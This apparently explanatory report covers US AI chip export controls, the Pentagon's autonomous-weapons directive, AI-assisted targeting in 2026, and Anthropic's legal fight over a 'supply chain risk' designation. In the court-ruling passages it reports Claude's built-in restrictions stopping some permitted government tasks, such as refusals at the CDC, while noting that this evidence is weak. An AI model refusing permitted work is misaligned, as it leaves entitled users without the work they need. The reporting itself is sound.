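According to the joint statement, 17 people have been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. In the case announced on 8 December 2025, prosecutors said that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, but not the company itself. They alleged that the defendants had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors in a scheme involving $2.5 billion worth of servers.

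BIS has also reached large settlements, though the largest were not about AI chips. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in 2025 to pay about $140 million in penalties over sales to a Chinese military university. In 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment sent to China's biggest chip manufacturer. Both are far larger than the FTC's penalties in its AI cases.

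The joint statement claims an "eighteen-fold increase" in penalties compared with the Biden administration but does not explain the calculation. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, during Biden's presidency, so eighteen times the Biden-era total would be at least $5.4 billion. The claim may be based on something other than total penalties, such as penalties in a particular period.

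Criminal cases account for only part of the chip smuggling, and its full scale is poorly known. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that even institutions on the American blacklist obtained chips.

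BIS has few people to stop this. According to CNAS, one American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, but that is still about a tenth of what Nvidia earned from H200 sales to China in one quarter.

The administration has also held back from using its powers. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported that officials delayed listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, because they wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, attacked guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained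 through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves.

Congress has become more active since the press scandal began in late October 2026. Huang and Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, and Huang gave a closed-door interview to members of two House committees on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want stricter export controls in the annual defence bill. In 2025, the Senate approved a similar measure, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. The January 2026 rule included a version of this priority, but BIS can change the rule without a vote in Congress.

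### Effects on Chinese AI

The controls have probably contributed to China's shortage of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

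Comparing one pair of sites is not enough to measure the gap between two countries, and the comparison leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The licence applications are further evidence of a shortage, since companies would have little reason to seek 3.4 million American chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By that figure, his bureau approved more than four times as many chips as Huawei could make in a year, though some analysts' estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher.

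Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of American ones, at least in the cyber abilities that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the limits of the first rule. Chinese developers have also found more efficient training methods, and American companies accuse them of copying the answers of American models. A chip shortage may limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve more than it limits how good its best model is.

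The controls also gave China more reason to develop its own chips. Beijing was already spending heavily on this before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Although nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, the evidence is consistent with a modest delay in China's best models and a much greater limit on how widely it can use them.

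### Dutch, Japanese and Chinese conduct

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of machines that China needs to make advanced chips. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China. It began requiring licences for some older machines in 2023 and extended this requirement in 2024. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. Neither country's rules name China, although both sets of rules are clearly aimed at it.

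Both countries also continued to trade heavily with China, which provided over a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. Their motives were mixed and included their alliance with the United States, and neither presented its controls mainly as AI safety policy. But their policy was steadier than that of the United States, which banned the H20, allowed it again three months later and then licensed a much stronger chip, while the Dutch kept tightening their controls from 2023 to 2025. Neither ally asked its companies for a share of their Chinese sales in return for licences.

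China also uses export controls as a bargaining tool. In 2023 it restricted gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In April 2025 it controlled several rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many other products, and that October it announced much broader controls. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Chinese officials have also held up imports of the H200, a delay that protects Huawei's market. China's conduct does not look more responsible than America's, and its leverage over rare earths helps explain why Washington has hesitated to enforce its own rules.

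### Safety policy or commercial advantage

The Biden administration justified the October 2022 rule by citing military uses, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The policy therefore aimed from the start both to prevent harm and to preserve American power.

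The safety case for the controls begins with the fact that no American law can make a Chinese developer test a model before release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, which gives the safety case some support. If the controls delay such models by even a few months, defenders have more time to repair software and prepare for biological threats.

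Delaying China's AI development makes the world safer only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the risks. The controls do not require American companies to slow down or test more carefully, and companies may use their lead to build stronger models instead. Critics also argue that the controls convince Beijing that the United States wants to hold China back, which encourages both sides to race.

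Chip controls also do little about dangerous models that need little computing power. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H200s without triggering the November rule, and those chips could reach the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models in about four days. The controls work mainly against very large models and numbers of users.

The decision to sell H200s is hard to defend as safety policy. Its supporters argue that sales take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get them "addicted" to it. But Beijing has restricted purchases to prevent such dependence, so the United States may supply chips during China's shortage and still lose the market afterwards. The government's 25% share of revenue also gives it a reason to approve more sales. On revenue of $2.4 billion, that share is $600 million,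 about 40 times CAISI's yearly funding.

Commercial interests also shape the debate outside government. Nvidia, which profits from chip sales to China, argues for allowing them, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues for strict controls. Either company could be right, but both have a commercial stake in the policy.

If chips are too dangerous to sell freely, BIS could make licences conditional on Chinese buyers testing any model trained on the chips for its ability to help make biological weapons before publishing its weights. Inspectors would struggle to check this inside China, and Beijing might forbid companies to agree. But BIS already requires buyers to screen remote users, which is also hard to check, and it could refuse further licences to a company that released an untested model.

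## Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's own rules

The United States justifies its chip controls partly by pointing to what China's military could do with AI. Its own military mostly uses AI under rules that the Defense Department writes for itself. The main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive binds everyone in the department, but it is not a statute, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it.

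### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, but it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a type of tank is not specific enough, so a missile that finds and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

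Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the phrase unclear in the update. American diplomats said in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

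Other requirements are more specific. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

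The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not weapons that target people. The exemptions exist because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Such weapons can still hit the wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three people. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons or mines.

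### An imagined drone in the review

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone that can hunt for mobile air-defence launchers after jamming has cut its radio link. An operator sets a search area of 100 square kilometres and a limit of 40 minutes, and the drone attacks any launcher it recognises. The drone is autonomous because the operator chooses a type of target rather than individual launchers. It needs senior review because the exemptions don't cover lethal weapons for attack. If the operator had to pick each launcher on a screen, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review, though it would still need testing and a legal review.

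Before developing the weapon, the Army needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment, stays within its limits on time and area, resists hacking, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check a preliminary legal review and the testing plans.

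Suppose tests then show that the drone mistakes one fuel lorry in 30 for a launcher. The directive calls for the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it sets no maximum error rate. The reviewers could reject the drone, demand better software, or approve the drone only for areas with little civilian traffic. At this second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three reviewers must verify that operators understand the drone and can switch it off, and that engineers can quickly correct its software.

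If the Army later wanted to use the drone to hunt artillery in a city, it would probably need both approvals again because the targets and surroundings would be new. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not formally cover the separate rules on testing or the law of war.

The Army could also say that it intends to use the drone only semi-autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but the switch requires no engineering work.

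CSIS calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". It is demanding on paper, but the public has no case to judge it by. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon after the update. Outsiders therefore do not know how many weapons the department has approved, rejected or excused from review.

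### The directive since January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) does not mention Directive 3000.09 but could weaken it. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That includes the directive's senior review, though there is no public evidence that the board has waived it.

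The strategy also directs officials to treat moving slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave entirely as intended. It requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", a term Anthropic refused.

Trump then ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and required an annual review. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable, controllable and tested, and it holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

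The deadline passed on 3 September. Almost three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 review as the current policy, and no new version was publicly known by early December. The delay may mean officials are taking care, but it leaves soldiers and contractors unsure which rules will apply to weapons now in development.

There is a good case for changing the review. Wood and Hamilton explain that militaries benefit from retraining a weapon's AI on recent battlefield data, but testing can take longer than building the next version. Even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour significantly, so skipping the tests would be dangerous. They propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. This could catch problems earlier, although advisers who help design a weapon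 may later find it harder to reject.

Congress could make the review harder to remove by writing it into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require operators to have ways to supervise and stop a weapon, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of this language came from two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The House version is vaguer and defers more to the Pentagon. Neither version had become law by early December.

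### Maven, Replicator and commercial models

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors to detect objects in real time, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Staff also use it to manage lists of targets and match them with weapons. The senior review does not cover Maven because it is not an autonomous weapon, even though its suggestions may influence whom the military attacks. The Pentagon awarded Palantir, the main contractor, up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. Maven had more than 20,000 users by mid-2025.

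Replicator, which the Biden administration announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, at a cost of about $1 billion. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, noted that the programme faced immense problems with technology and staffing. News reports suggest that it had delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work. The Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, up from about $225 million the year before, though most of the money depended on a separate budget bill. Another programme, Drone Dominance, has about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones, many of them steered by a pilot.

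Hegseth announced a larger reorganisation on 30 September 2026, a new command meant to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team setting it up wants it to begin work by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the team's memo notes that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The memo's description of the mission, to build uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply, does not mention safety or human judgment.

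The department has also bought commercial language models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it launched GenAI.mil, which offers such models to its three million staff. They probably use the models mostly for office work. But under the January strategy, the department plans to use AI agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy calls for the newest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for such serious uses.

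### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

The main evidence comes from the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American forces said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March their regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed they were using several advanced AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decision on what to attack. The military also confirmed it had used cheap one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. Nobody has shown publicly that these drones chose their own targets.

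Other claims rest on unnamed sources. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that the military used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. These reports are plausible because Claude was available on classified networks, but they do not show how much the AI's suggestions affected any particular attack.

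On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated information about the site. Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped select the target. The evidence made public that month did not show that it had. Outdated data can mislead human analysts too, but they have less time to notice a mistake when a system processes hundreds of targets a day.

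Cooper's assurance that a person makes the final decision would be true whether that person studied the evidence for an hour or approved a computer's suggestion in 20 seconds. The military has not published how long its staff spent on each target, how often they rejected suggestions, or how often the software was wrong.

### Cuts to weapons testing and civilian protection

The Pentagon has cut two offices that could help answer such questions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has important duties under Directive 3000.09. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request sought to cut its funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring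 that autonomous weapons work as expected, so Congress would also have to restore its funding.

The second cut affected the people who work to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. The Biden administration began a department-wide programme for this in 2022, and Congress required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by law. Hegseth's department moved to close much of the programme in 2025, and news reports in 2026 found that most of its staff had left. Defenders of the cuts argue that commanders and military lawyers already have a duty to protect civilians. But commanders are poorly placed to investigate their own strikes, and they rarely have time to look for a recurring fault in an AI system by comparing mistakes across many operations.

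In a November memo, Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use weapons against drones as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Drones do threaten American bases, and the memo still requires legal reviews, but the new rule makes approving a request easier than refusing it.

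### The Political Declaration, A Coruña and nuclear weapons

The United States once led efforts to set international norms for military AI. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which resembles its own directive. Endorsing states promise to review weapons' legality, train users, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch them off. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia or India. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so it depends on American diplomacy. The United States has since turned away from such agreements.

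The change was visible at international conferences on responsible military AI. The United States and China both backed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France and Germany, signed a declaration of 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China signed. The principles were voluntary and covered matters such as human responsibility, testing and training, most of which were already part of American policy.

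Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries. It does not define human control or provide for checks, and an AI system could still mislead a president by reporting an attack that is not happening. But the statement was useful because each side fears that the other might automate its response.

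Biden had adopted a similar rule a month earlier. A framework issued with his National Security Memorandum 25 barred using AI to remove people from the steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The published part of Trump's text does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may. A 2024 defence law still states that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in nuclear decisions. The ban in the Senate draft would be clearer and harder to revoke.

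### The General Assembly votes

The United Nations General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons in three successive years. Its resolutions do not bind states.

| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | Progress towards negotiating an agreement | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

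In 2025 the United States joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against the resolution. The 2025 text called more strongly for negotiations, which partly explains the change in the American vote. But Britain, which also doubts the need for a treaty, voted for all three resolutions.

The United States has long preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in a Geneva expert group under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Every major military power takes part, but the group decides by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The group has discussed the subject since 2017 without producing a treaty.

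### China, Russia, Britain and Israel compared

China says it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. A weapon counts only if it is lethal, impossible to stop once launched, free of human involvement throughout, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways its makers did not expect. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. China has published no rules comparable to Directive 3000.09 and abstained in the UN votes of 2023 and 2025. Its military has displayed drone swarms and armed robots, but outsiders know little about what these may do without an operator.

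Russia has published only a general outline of its policy, opposes a treaty, and voted against all three resolutions. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to find and select targets. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but it based this account on captured drones. Ukraine also uses drones that can complete an attack on their own after jamming cuts their link to the pilot.

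British policy comes closest to American policy. Since 2022 Britain has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase is about as vague as the American one, but the British policy excludes a category of weapon, which the Pentagon's directive does not. In 2024 Britain also published detailed internal rules on making military AI dependable. Britain has far fewer such weapons to govern, so it gives up less by restricting them.

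Israel has endorsed the Political Declaration but has not published a comparable policy. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts. Without a detailed public standard, outsiders cannot judge whether the reported practice broke Israel's own rules.

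### Open rules or permissive rules

Defenders of the American record have a strong point about openness. Anyone can read the directive's definitions, exemptions and review criteria, and critics can identify its loopholes only because the Pentagon published the text. Of the four other countries, only Britain publishes anything similar. Lawfare welcomed the 2023 update for making clearer which weapons need extra scrutiny. The directive also requires practical steps, such as testing weapons against an enemy that adapts, that a treaty of general principles might not.

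The Pentagon publishes its rules but not the decisions it makes under them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this lack of transparency, along with the waiver and the undefined standard of judgment. The department could publish yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming a weapon or helping an enemy.

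Critics who say that the rules permit nearly everything are mostly right about which weapons the United States may build. The directive requires officials to consider risks, but it does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. The law of war does limit how American commanders may use these weapons, because it forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But the legality of each attack depends on what a commander could reasonably know, and a commander may not know why an AI system chose its target.

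The main argument against a treaty is that nobody could verify compliance. The same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software, and an inspector cannot know what software an engineer will install later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior American defence leaders have said the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia's conduct in Ukraine makes this a serious concern. But it applies much less to a narrower agreement, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would still allow missile defences and anti-tank weapons. States could also agree to investigate suspected violations after an attack, as they do with other breaches of the law of war.

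These objections also do not explain why the United States refused the voluntary principles at A Coruña. The principles did not rely on verification and would not have prevented it from building any weapon. The United States would have given up little by signing them, and doing so would have put some pressure on China, which also did not sign.

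## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws meant to protect government computer systems from sabotage. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally.

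### How the contract talks broke down

Judge Rita Lin's 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the talks. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and also awarded it the July 2025 contract. The terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always barred the two disputed uses.

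In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. His objection on weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and that objection could lapse as the technology improved.

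Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

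Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under-secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and said the two sides were "very close".

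### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The company has published only extracts of the contract.

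The published weapons clause in OpenAI's contract applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weak because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules in force at signing, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract's limits. The company also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a drone.

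Critics pointed out that the first surveillance terms mostly restated existing law. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei had called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and later apologised for the memo's tone. His criticism is a fairer description of the weapons clause than of the amended surveillance clause, which goes beyond what the law clearly requires.

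OpenAI also kept control of its own technical safeguards, so its models might also refuse a military task. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI but cited a similar risk as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

### What a supply chain risk designation does

A designation excludes a supplier from certain government technology contracts and bars other contractors from using that supplier on those contracts. The laws behind it target hidden threats, such as a foreign spy agency planting malicious code in a part that ends up in a weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

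Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
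| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could instead have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

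A company that sells the Navy planning software with Claude built in would have to replace Claude if the designation covers that contract. It could still use Claude in its commercial business, and perhaps even as a general tool for writing the Navy's software. Justice Department lawyers accepted these limits on the designation in the California case, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But they were describing the older law, and the Pentagon could still forbid such uses by other means.

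More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

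### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and gave final judgment on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had said in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond before acting.

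She held that openly insisting on a contract term is not the kind of covert act Congress meant the 2010 law to cover. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain why less intrusive measures would not work. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was relying mainly on its distrust of the company.

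Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supplies during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

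The D.C. Circuit then upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

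These incidents are weaker evidence than they sound. Lin's ruling describes one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

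Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's main argument on free speech, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. This explains well why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in work unrelated to the military.

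Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May, she had called it "a spectacular overreach", Courthouse News reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, when the record of Congress's debates suggests that the law was aimed at different threats.

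The different wording of the two laws explains some of the conflict between the courts, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But the courts also disagreed about free speech and due process, where the wording matters much less.

### What remains on appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was publicly known by early December.

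For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's judgment blocks Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law. The government had also appealed her temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

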